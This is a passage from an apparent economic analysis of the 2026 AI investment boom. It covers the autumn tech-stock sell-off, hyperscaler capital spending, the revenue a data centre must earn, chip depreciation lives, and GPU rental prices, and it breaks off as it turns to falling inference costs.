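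The three teams in the table agree most clearly on Tesla, which they all flagged for a period that included 2020 and 2021. Tesla is mainly a carmaker, and its share price surged before ChatGPT was released.

None of these studies covers the later events of 2026. According to State Street's *Mind on the Market* (2026), an index of chip shares outperformed the seven large technology companies by nearly 80 percentage points between the start of the year and 10 July. Sarkar and Wells found many of their signs of a bubble in chip companies, and much of this rise probably came after their data ended.

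### The fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 6 October 2026, then began to fall. On 5 November, two days after the Democrats' sweeping victory in the midterm elections, it lost 5.5%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025. That left it almost 12% below the record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The S&P 500 fell by 4.4%, Stanciuc reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

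Shares in companies that make chips or depend on new construction fell most. The chipmaker AMD lost 17% that day, Nvidia 9% and the main index of chip shares 12%. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, fell by 10% and 15%, and each had now lost at least half its value since 6 October. Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2.2%.

The chip index fell to its lowest level in more than six months, and many analysts expected further selling. But the Nasdaq would have had to lose about another third of its value to reach the 40% fall that Greenwood and colleagues counted as a crash in an industry's shares.

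Is this what a bursting bubble looks like? It could be, but bad news can produce the same fall. Take a share that pays $10 a year for ever and costs $200, which is a fair price at a discount rate of 5%. Its price could fall by 12%, to $176, for any of these reasons:

- **Policy:** new limits on construction reduce the expected payment from $10 a year to $8.80.
- **Financing:** higher interest rates raise the return that investors demand from 5% to about 5.7%.
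- **A bubble:** the share was only ever worth $176, and buyers stop expecting to resell it for more.

There was plenty of bad news of the first two kinds. Investors feared that newly elected Democrats, especially state governors, would slow the building of data centres. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the American capacity due to open in 2028. Interest rates had risen since late summer, which made it harder for smaller companies to borrow. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record of about $12.70 a year for every $100 on 5 November.

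The timing supports the policy explanation more strongly for the sharp fall after the election than for the earlier falls. By The Straits Times' count, the Nasdaq's drop on 5 November was its fifth of more than 500 points since mid-October. Investors may have expected the election result, or they may already have been worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending.

The pattern across companies doesn't settle the question either. Chipmakers and companies that rely on borrowed money lost more than Amazon, which already has many data centres and earns money in other ways. That would be expected if new limits delay construction. But a bubble would probably also have been largest in the shares that had risen most, and chip shares had risen enormously earlier in the year. Both explanations may be true, because bad news can burst a bubble.

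The standard test might not help with the new data, because it can respond to an accelerating fall as well as to a rise. Comparing similar companies that plan to build in different places would be more useful. If policy caused the fall, share prices should have fallen further for companies building in states with new limits than for those building elsewhere. If a state later lifts its limits or interest rates come down, a full recovery in share prices would suggest that the news had mattered. If prices stayed low even though forecasts of future cash had recovered, a burst bubble would become more plausible, although investors might instead have decided that AI shares were riskier than they had thought.

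## How much revenue the data centres need

Share prices reflect what investors expect data centres to earn. Testing the investment claim requires comparing what the data centres actually earn with what they need to earn, which depends first on their cost.

### What the companies spend

In 2020, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent about $97 billion on capex between them, as Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution. By 2026 they were on course to spend about eight times as much. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assembled the later figures, mostly from company filings (in billions of dollars):

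| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The 2026 forecasts are already a little out of date. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by October the four largest companies, not counting Oracle, expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. They had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September.

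The 2027 estimates are much less certain, because none of the companies had published a figure for that year. Wachter and Wachter based the estimates on signed contracts, leases and recent growth. Since then, Amazon has said it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Alphabet's multi-year purchase commitments grew from $332 billion at the end of March to $924 billion at the end of September. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

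### Why published totals differ

Newspapers and analysts give quite different spending totals for the same year, mainly because they include different companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) leaves out Oracle and includes SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The market research firm TrendForce includes four Chinese companies (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

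| Source | Companies | 2026 ($ billion) | 2027 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | 720–740 | About 1,000 |
| Wachter and Wachter | The same four and Oracle | 755 | 1,090 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | The same four and Oracle | More than 800 | No figure |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | The same four and SpaceX | Up to 828 | No figure for these companies |
| Telecompaper | The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | 957 | More than 1,500 |

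Capex totals also depend on accounting. Wachter and Wachter's 2025 total of $381 billion is well below the $448 billion in *The Capex Cycle*, partly because they used Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years. Microsoft's ended in June 2025, so its $65 billion leaves out the $49 billion it spent in the following six months. Meta includes some lease payments in its capex, and Oracle leaves out chips that its customers supply or pay for in advance. Some of the spending has little to do with AI, since only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026 went to its cloud business.

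A prediction about capex in 2027 should therefore name the companies and the accounting line, or both sides could claim to have been right.

Forecasts have so far been too low. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion of capital spending in 2026 by eight of the nine companies in the last row, all except ByteDance. A year later, TrendForce's forecast for 2026 had risen by more than $400 billion, and the addition of ByteDance can explain only a small part of that increase.

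Some of the increase pays for more expensive parts and adds no computing power. About $25 billion of the $190 billion that Microsoft planned to spend as of May 2026 reflected higher component prices, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). Memory chips have become especially expensive. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that their share of cloud companies' capex will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while total capex grows by 50%.

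On those numbers, for every $100 of capex in 2026, spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102, while spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48. That fall is hard to believe when the companies are still putting up buildings. Alphabet currently spends about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on all servers and networking equipment, so memory alone is unlikely to reach 68% of capex. But even a smaller rise in memory prices makes it harder to earn the money back, because the data centre costs more and provides no more computing to sell.

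### From announced plans to finished buildings

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus, which uses about as much power as 850,000 American homes, costs $41 billion. He projects that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts after that.

At $41 billion per gigawatt, 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's total for 2025 to 2032 is higher, at $10.3 trillion, because he assumes costs rise by 4% a year and includes early spending on campuses that open after 2032. That spending averages 3.63% of American GDP a year.

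Van Nieuwerburgh gave comparable figures for earlier American investment booms in a podcast interview, which 许 published in Chinese in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. They differ a good deal from those in Van Nieuwerburgh's first draft, six months earlier:

| Boom | Share of GDP per year, March 2026 draft | Share of GDP per year, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | No figure | 0.66% |
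| Railways | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Electrification | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and internet | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| AI, 2025 to 2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% |

AI ranks first in both columns, but the gaps are approximate. Van Nieuwerburgh warned that the historical figures do not all measure the same things, and that railway investment exceeded 4% of GDP in some years. AI's projected average is lower. Faster economic growth would reduce AI's share, but only to about 3% if the economy grew by 4% a year after inflation.

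A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the railway figure measures actual spending, while most of the AI figure measures spending that developers plan. The comparison therefore depends on how many of the planned data centres are built.

*Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (2025), by Brandsaas, Garcia and other Federal Reserve economists, uses records of American construction projects from 2003 to September 2025. These include about 1,700 data centres whose outcome was known. Developers had abandoned 33% of them. The others took 11 months on average to go from planning to construction, and a $1 billion project then took about 19 months to build.

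The economists then simulated what would happen to the projects on record in September 2025. In each run, they assumed that projects were abandoned at random at about the historical rate, and they spread the cost of each remaining project evenly over its construction period. Over 1,000 runs, American data-centre investment rose on average from a yearly rate of $180 billion at the end of 2025 to $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. In nine runs out of ten, the second-quarter figure was between about $240 billion and $450 billion.

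Beyond a year or so, the answer depends on plans that nobody has made yet. The yearly rate at the end of 2027 would be about $360 billion if new plans arrived at a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace, $610 billion if the pace held, and $920 billion if it doubled. A projection to 2032 must be much less certain.

If a third of Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion were never spent, the remaining $6.9 trillion would average 2.4% of GDP a year, only slightly more than the railways. The historical abandonment rate may also be a poor guide to today's projects. Half of the data centres in the Federal Reserve study cost about $10 million or less, and only 169 cost more than $250 million, whereas a single large AI campus costs tens of billions. Brandsaas and colleagues also simulated each project's fate separately, although a credit shortage could stop many projects at once. The true range of outcomes is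 therefore probably wider than the simulated one.

### What one campus has to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh's costs make it possible to calculate how much a one-gigawatt campus must earn. Of the $41 billion, about $28 billion pays for chips and other equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power connections. The rest of the calculation depends on assumptions:

- The equipment earns money for 5 years and the buildings and power connections for 20.
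- Investors want a return of 10% a year.
- The campus earns the same amount every year.

The annuity formula, which banks use to set mortgage payments, gives the yearly amount $A$ that repays a cost $K$ over $n$ years with a return of $r$:

$$A = K\,\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

For the equipment, this is $28 billion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵), or $7.39 billion a year. For the buildings and power connections, it is $13 billion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻²⁰), or $1.53 billion. The campus therefore has to earn about $8.9 billion a year on top of its electricity and staff costs.

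The next table shows the equipment payment for each year, in billions of dollars. Investors first receive a 10% return on the money they still have invested, and the rest of the payment repays some of that money.

| Year | Still tied up at start | 10% return | Money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.00 | 2.80 | 4.59 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 2.34 | 5.04 |
| 3 | 18.37 | 1.84 | 5.55 |
| 4 | 12.82 | 1.28 | 6.10 |
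| 5 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 6.71 |

In the accounts, the campus costs only $6.25 billion a year ($28 billion spread over 5 years plus $13 billion spread over 20). If it had $7 billion left after running costs, it would report a $750 million profit but still fall short of what investors want.

Electricity is a small part of the annual cost. A campus that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed $70 each, that would cost about $0.6 billion and bring the total to $9.5 billion. Such a campus holds roughly 420,000 AI chips, so the operator would need to take in about $2.60 per chip-hour if all of them were rented around the clock. SpaceX's share prospectus of May 2026 valued computing at a rental price of $3.33 per chip-hour, according to Wachter and Wachter. At that price the operator would need to rent out about 78% of the chip-hours, though rental prices vary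 with the type of chip.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If investors wanted a 15% return, the charge before electricity and staff would rise from $8.9 billion to $10.4 billion. It would also be $10.4 billion if the equipment lasted four years, but $8.0 billion if it lasted six, the life Alphabet generally uses for servers in its accounts. If chips earn less each year as they age, the campus has to earn more than the average at the start.

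AI users have to pay developers more than the data centre receives, because developers have other costs. Anthropic took in $1.72 for each dollar of computing expense in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss. At that ratio, developers would need about $16 billion of annual revenue to support a campus that charges $9.5 billion a year.

### From one campus to the industry

In this example, each dollar of capex has to earn about 22 cents a year. Subtracting the $155 billion that the five hyperscalers spent in 2022 from each later year's total roughly removes spending unrelated to the boom. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, that leaves $1.76 trillion of extra spending from 2025 to 2027, which would have to earn about $380 billion a year after running costs.

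By comparison, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at about $108 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet and Meta also use AI chips to select advertisements, and cloud companies rent chips to many other businesses, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure a shortfall. Outsiders can't add up the income from these uses because the hyperscalers don't report it separately.

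The same method gives about $1.6 trillion a year for Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 gigawatts, or nearly 4% of American GDP in 2032 if the economy grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. This estimate is much weaker, because developers may never build many of those campuses, and those they do build may cost more than $41 billion. Customers outside the United States would also provide part of the revenue.

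### Earlier estimates of the gap

The best known of these calculations is *AI's $600B Question*, which David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia published in June 2024. Cahn started with a forecast that Nvidia would soon be selling $150 billion of chips a year. He doubled this because chips make up only about half the cost of owning and running a data centre. He doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a gross margin of 50%, which brought the revenue needed to $600 billion a year. Even with generous guesses about AI revenue, he estimated that the industry was about $500 billion short.

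The $600 billion is the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their whole lives. But if companies keep buying chips at the same rate, their yearly revenue must eventually reach the same figure. If chips last five years, for instance, five yearly batches would be in use at once, each bringing in $120 billion a year.

The forecast of Nvidia's sales was about right. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, an annual rate of $142 billion. OpenAI's revenue was $3.4 billion a year in mid-2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic together now bring in $108 billion a year. That is less than a fifth of Cahn's $600 billion target, though it leaves out the hyperscalers' own AI revenue. The five companies' capex has more than tripled, so the same method would now produce a much larger target. Cahn set no deadline, so nobody can say that the estimate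 has failed.

In September 2025 the consultancy Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. Bain expected new data centres to require about $500 billion of capex a year, and assumed that a healthy cloud business earns about four dollars of revenue for each dollar of capex. Four companies alone will spend more than $500 billion in 2026, far earlier than Bain expected, while its revenue estimate is for 2030. The four-to-one ratio is hard for a fast-growing business to meet, because it has to build capacity before its customers arrive.

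Using a method closer to the payback calculation above, JPMorgan's analysts estimated in November 2025 that AI investment through 2030 would need $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to return 10%. That is equivalent to about $35 a month from every iPhone user. OpenAI and Anthropic have reached about a sixth of the $650 billion. Whether the rest can plausibly be earned depends mostly on businesses, which pay far more than $35 a month for a programmer to use AI.

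### What companies would have to believe

Wachter and Wachter instead take the spending as given and work out how much more productive AI must have become to justify it. Economists call this revealed preference, because it infers beliefs from behaviour.

Wachter and Wachter's model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each additional data centre earns a little less than the one before, so AI companies build until the last dollar of capital earns just enough to cover depreciation, set at 25% a year, and the return investors want, set at 15%. If AI becomes twice as productive, every data centre earns more, and companies expand until they have twice as much capital. The growth in capital therefore shows how much companies believe productivity has grown.

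In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If that was just enough to replace the 25% of their capital that wore out, they had $620 billion of capital. Between 2024 and 2027 they will have spent an estimated $2,452 billion. Suppose productivity multiplied by $J$ at the start of this period. The money then had to replace worn-out capital in the first year, expand the total from $620 billion to $J$ times as much, and replace a quarter of the larger total in each of the next three years. Solving for $J$ gives

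$$J = \frac{2452/620 + 0.75}{1.75} \approx 2.7$$

Of the $2,452 billion, about $155 billion replaces old capital in the first year, $1,047 billion pays for the expansion and $1,250 billion maintains it, so more than half of the spending goes on replacement. If productivity has risen by less than 2.7 times, the investment will lose money by the investment claim's standard.

The estimate for 2027 makes up nearly half of the total, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. If the companies spent no more in 2027 than the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the required jump would be about 2.4 times.

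Wachter and Wachter then consider what might follow. They assume that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP | AI's share of the economy | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
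| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump occurs. The range of 5% to 58% follows from that choice, so the probabilities are not estimates.

In the moderate scenario, yearly capex falls by about 60% from its 2027 level because the companies have built what they need and only have to maintain it. The fall happens even though every dollar spent up to then earned its required return. This is a further reason not to treat a steep fall in capex as evidence for the investment claim, although such a fall would hurt chipmakers and could lower their share prices.

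The model can't show that the jump of 2.7 times has happened, because it assumes that the companies are, on the whole, investing wisely, and the investment claim is that they are not. If their managers were badly mistaken about demand, they would spend the same money and the formula would give the same answer. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and write that the jump is in the investment data "but not yet in productivity data".

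They also acknowledge that a race could push spending above what the companies' beliefs about AI would justify. To allow for this, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required jump ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so even a company that expected to win would have to believe in a large jump. The working paper from the Bank for International Settlements estimated that companies in the race invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. If, to adjust for that, only two-thirds of the $2,452 billion is taken to reflect the companies' beliefs about AI, the formula gives a jump of about 1.9 times.

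## How long AI chips keep their earning power

The calculation for a one-gigawatt campus assumed that its $28 billion of chips and other equipment would earn money for five years. A different life changes what the campus has to earn. The last column assumes a rent of $3.33 per chip-hour, the figure in SpaceX's prospectus:

| Equipment life | Yearly charge | Rent needed per chip-hour, including electricity | Share of chip-hours the campus must rent out |
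|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.8 billion | $3.64 | 109% |
| 5 years | $8.9 billion | $2.59 | 78% |
| 7 years | $7.3 billion | $2.14 | 64% |

If the equipment lasted only three years, investors could not earn their 10% even if the campus rented out every chip around the clock. Losing two years of equipment life would add $3.9 billion to the yearly charge, far more than the $1.6 billion saved by gaining two years.

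### Burry's accusation

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who had predicted the American housing collapse of 2008, said that large technology companies were overestimating how long their chips would last. Assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense, called depreciation, and so raises reported profit. According to Fortune (2025), Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, which would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. The understatement would average about $59 billion a year. By comparison, in June 2026 *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (李) put the yearly depreciation of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $116 billion.

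The useful life a company assumes for its chips matters most while spending is growing, because a longer life postpones the depreciation expense. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips in one year, $20 billion in the next and $40 billion in the third. In the third year, it records $11.7 billion of depreciation if it assumes a six-year life and $23.3 billion if it assumes a three-year life. But if it then keeps buying $40 billion of chips every year, its depreciation will eventually reach $40 billion a year in both cases.

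Burry called the practice a fraud. This is the weakest part of his accusation, because the companies publish the useful lives they assume and the effect of each change, so investors can redo the calculations. The companies' estimates may still be wrong, even if they are sincere.

### The lives that companies use

These are the lives the five hyperscalers have disclosed for servers, including the chips inside them:

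| Company | Useful life | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers | Down from 6 in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Up from 5 in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 4 in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in January 2023 |
| Oracle | 6 years | Up from 5 in the financial year that began in June 2024 |

Amazon shortened its useful-life estimate in the same month that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon gave the faster pace of AI development as its reason. The change applied only to a subset of its servers and networking equipment, according to the filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Hudson Labs reports that the changes reduced Amazon's 2025 net income by $1.0 billion and increased Meta's by $2.59 billion.

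The newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet finds it odd that a six-month change in the assumed life of equipment affected Meta more than a one-year change affected Amazon, which has more equipment. The two figures may be compatible, because Amazon's change covered only some of its servers and it also leases a lot of equipment. But outsiders can't check this from the accounts.

In *Hyperscaler depreciation* (September 2026), Cooper was not persuaded that the asset lives are unreasonable, and put more blame on American accounting rules. The rules don't require a company to give the parts of an asset separate lives, even if some wear out sooner. They also apply a new estimate only to future years. Suppose a company buys $60 million of servers with a four-year life and records $15 million of depreciation a year. After two years it extends the life to six, and spreads the remaining $30 million over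 four more years at $7.5 million a year. If it had used six years from the start, it would have recorded $10 million a year. So even if six years is exactly right, its profits in the last four years look better than a six-year life justifies.

### When an old chip stops being worth running

A chip's economic life ends when its owner would do better to switch it off. That date is not determined by when the chip physically fails or when the owner finishes writing off its cost in the accounts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, replies that the fact that chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough.

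Electricity costs alone are unlikely to make operators retire old chips soon. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* estimates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips costs $240,000 to $410,000 a year to operate, or 38 to 65 cents per chip-hour. The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020 and which uses less power, still rented for $1.64 an hour in November 2026.

The answer changes if the owner can't get more power. Suppose two old chips use as much electricity as one new chip. The old ones rent for $2 an hour each and the new one for $7, so replacing them would bring in an extra $3 an hour. Using the campus figures, equipment costs about $67,000 per chip, or $2 an hour over five years with a 10% return. The owner should therefore replace the old chips, even though they still earn much more than their running costs. If the new chip rented for $5.50, the extra income would be $1.50 an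 hour, and the owner should keep the old ones.

Critics sometimes use a stricter definition of obsolescence. One of them, Brightman, considers hardware obsolete once its revenue no longer covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital (Fortune, 2026). An owner may sensibly keep using a chip that is obsolete by this definition, because the money spent on it is gone either way. Brightman's definition is the right one for the investment claim, but how long a chip stays in use depends on its running costs and the value of its power supply.

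Owners can also move old chips to less demanding work. theCUBE Research expects chips that train today's most demanding models to serve other uses later. Even so, it thinks Nvidia's faster chip releases will shorten the typical accounting life of a chip from six years to five.

### What a six-year life implies for rents

Rents provide a test that doesn't depend on the companies' own estimates. To apply it, we need to know what rents would make the accounts right. Suppose a chip costs $60,000 and its owner wants to earn 10% each year on the value still in the accounts. With a six-year life, the chip loses $10,000 of that value a year. In the first year it must earn this $10,000 plus 10% of $60,000, or $16,000 after running costs. In the second it must earn $10,000 plus 10% of $50,000, and so on:

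| Year | Needed with a six-year life | Needed with a three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | $26,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $24,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $22,000 |
| 4 | $13,000 | Nothing |
| 5 | $12,000 | Nothing |
| 6 | $11,000 | Nothing |

A six-year life is therefore a strong assumption. It requires that rents fall by no more than about 6% of their starting level each year, so that the chip still earns at least 69% of its first-year income in year six.

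The best data for this test are rents for Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. The research firm SemiAnalysis includes a history of these rents, compiled partly from surveys of buyers and sellers, in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. (GPUs are the type of chip that does most AI computing.) One-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 per chip-hour in the first half of 2023, with a midpoint of $3.05. By October 2025, in the chip's third year, the midpoint had dropped to $1.70, compared with about $2.67 on a six-year schedule, so Burry's warning a few weeks later was well timed. But by April 2026, as the fourth year began, the midpoint had recovered to $2.40, close to the $2.48 on the schedule.

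The H100 has clearly outlasted a three-year life, but it is not yet clear whether it will last six, and the result depends on the starting date. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index, which gives the most weight to the large cloud companies. It fell 58%, from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, compared with the drop of about 13% that the schedule allows. However, rents in 2023 reflected an earlier chip shortage and may have been far above what owners needed.

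### The rise in rents during 2026

Recent rises in rents are evidence that old chips are not quickly becoming useless. Carmen Li, who runs the index maker Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents for all chips fell in 2025. From January 2026, on-demand rents for the A100, the H100 and the much newer B200 rose by 15 to 20%.

Later figures for the B200 show a much larger price rise. The venture capitalist Tunguz reported in spring that its price had more than doubled in six weeks on an index from the company Ornn, and that its premium over the older H200 had widened from $0.28 to $1.80. The H200 figures below are the B200 prices minus that premium. The November prices come from Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page, which also lists the company's chip indexes. The December prices come from *Бульбашка ШІ тримається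 упевнено* (Сизов, 2026).

| Chip | Index | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Silicon Data | No figure | $1.64 (21 November) |
| H100 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | $1.50–2.05 (January) | $2.10–2.70 (April) |
| H100 | Silicon Data | No figure | $3.10 (21 November) |
| H200 | Ornn | About $2.03 (early March) | About $3.15 (mid-April) |
| B200 | Ornn | $2.31 (early March) | $8.92 (early December) |
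| B200 | SemiAnalysis, composite | $3.68 (April) | $6.62 (early December) |

Longer contracts are better evidence than hourly prices, because a customer who expects rents to collapse will not commit for years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before, in some cases until 2028. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Silicon Data had found long contracts sometimes cost more than on-demand rental, because some buyers were anxious to secure future capacity. But SemiAnalysis gives no count of the renewals, and it has a commercial interest in this market, since it sells rental data and helps arrange deals.

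Comparing chips on the same day gives critics better support, because a general shortage raises rents for all of them. On 21 November, an H100 rented for 45% as much as a B200 on Silicon Data's indexes, and an A100 for 53% as much as an H100. Each generation therefore rented for roughly half as much as the one after it. If Nvidia releases a generation every two years and the newest chip always rents for the same amount, a chip will earn half its original rent after two years and a quarter after four, a faster decline than the six-year schedule allows. The H100 returned close to its schedule only because rents rose across the market.

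An A100 rented out today may also be much younger than the A100 design, because Nvidia kept making the chip for years. And rental indexes cover only chips that still work.

### Why a shortage is a poor test

The indexes give different prices for the same chip. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure came from only 36 listings, and the two measures cover different providers and dates. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price for the H100 rose by 38%, while its composite index hardly moved.

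A bigger problem is that rents can be high for reasons unrelated to how well chips age. In early 2026 memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices sharply, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations. SemiAnalysis says this kept supply off the market as demand was growing. Existing chips then rented for more. Scarce electricity or credit would have the same effect, so a financing squeeze could raise the rents of chips already running even as it made the boom more fragile.

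High chip rents are also a cost to AI developers. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, Axios, 2026) notes that token prices fell during 2026 while chip rents rose, and that growth in spending on AI slowed sharply even as usage surged. Rents can't keep rising for long unless developers' customers eventually pay for them.

The shortage may make the dispute about chip life less important for chips already in use. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) says that a B200 now pays for itself in about nine months. At Ornn's price, nine months of continuous rental brings in about $59,000, which is less than the $67,000 per chip that equipment costs in the campus example, or the $98,000 with buildings and power connections included. Most owners also rent out their chips on long contracts, usually at lower prices. Still, an owner who recovers the cost in two years has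 little reason to worry about whether the chip still earns money in its sixth. Companies ordering chips now face more risk, because the chips may arrive after the shortage has ended.

Some signs of an end appeared in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* followed in early December. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX cut the rent it charged for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour as Anthropic returned chips. New American limits on Chinese users' remote access to advanced chips also freed some capacity.

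The index makers saw little effect from the limits. Ornn recorded one small drop in on-demand prices when they began, and Silicon Data found no evidence of weaker demand. According to Сизов, the head of one computing provider told TechCrunch that perhaps one gigawatt would return to the market, too little to cause a glut. But stable prices are weaker evidence of steady demand than they seem, because providers usually leave on-demand prices unchanged and let the share of chips in use rise or fall, as SemiAnalysis explains. Idle chips can therefore accumulate for some time before a price index changes.

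If supply caught up and B200 rents halved from their November level, the H100 would rent for about $1.55 and the A100 for $0.82, assuming the ratios between generations stayed the same. Both rents would probably still cover the chips' running costs. But the H100's would be far below its six-year schedule, so owners could keep the chip running for years and still have overstated their profits.

### What lenders accept as security

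Lenders care how long chips keep their value because they may have to sell the chips if a borrower defaults. In practice, they have relied mostly on payments from the borrower's customer. A company that rents out chips signs a contract of four or five years, often with a hyperscaler, and borrows for the same period against the contract and the chips. If the customer pays, the lender is repaid whatever happens to market rents. SemiAnalysis says that most banks still understand the economics of AI computing poorly and have few tools for pricing the risk. A low interest rate on such a loan is therefore weak evidence that the lender expects the chips to keep their value.

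Nvidia has also promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers, CFi.CN reports. A guarantee makes lending safer, but the lender then relies more on Nvidia's finances than on the chips.

The clearest evidence that credit has tightened comes from borrowing without such protection. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, write that 96% of CoreWeave's existing debt costs about 7% a year, because most of its customers have top credit ratings. Investors now want 15 to 16% on its ordinary bonds. The higher rate may reflect doubts about CoreWeave's business generally, so it doesn't show that lenders have lowered their estimates of how long chips last.

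A higher financing rate could be as costly as a shorter equipment life. Repaying $28 billion of equipment over five years takes $6.8 billion a year at 7% and $8.4 billion at 15%. The extra $1.5 billion a year is about what the campus would lose if its equipment lasted four years instead of five.

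## Whether falling inference costs support or undermine the investment

Chip rents can stay high only while AI developers can sell the chips' output for more than it costs to produce. The price of that output has been falling very quickly. Defenders of the spending expect lower prices to increase use enough that revenue still grows, while critics expect customers to get the same work done for less money.

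### Four meanings of "cost"

People who argue about the cost of AI may have any of these in mind:

- Price per token is what a customer pays for a fixed amount of text.
- Price at fixed capability is the lowest price at which some model reaches a given test score.
- Cost per task is the price per token times the number of tokens the task uses.
- The provider's own cost is what the developer spends on computing to produce the answer.

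Suppose a law firm always checks its contracts with the best model available. This year's model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens per contract, so each contract costs 2 cents to check. Next year's model costs $5 per million tokens, but it reasons at length before answering and uses 40,000 tokens per contract. The cost per contract has risen tenfold to 20 cents, even though the price per token has halved.

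A small new model may do the job as well as this year's best for 0.2 cents, in which case the price of that level of capability has fallen tenfold. These figures don't show whether the developer makes money, because an answer that sells for 20 cents might cost 5 or 25 cents to produce.

### How fast a given test score gets cheaper

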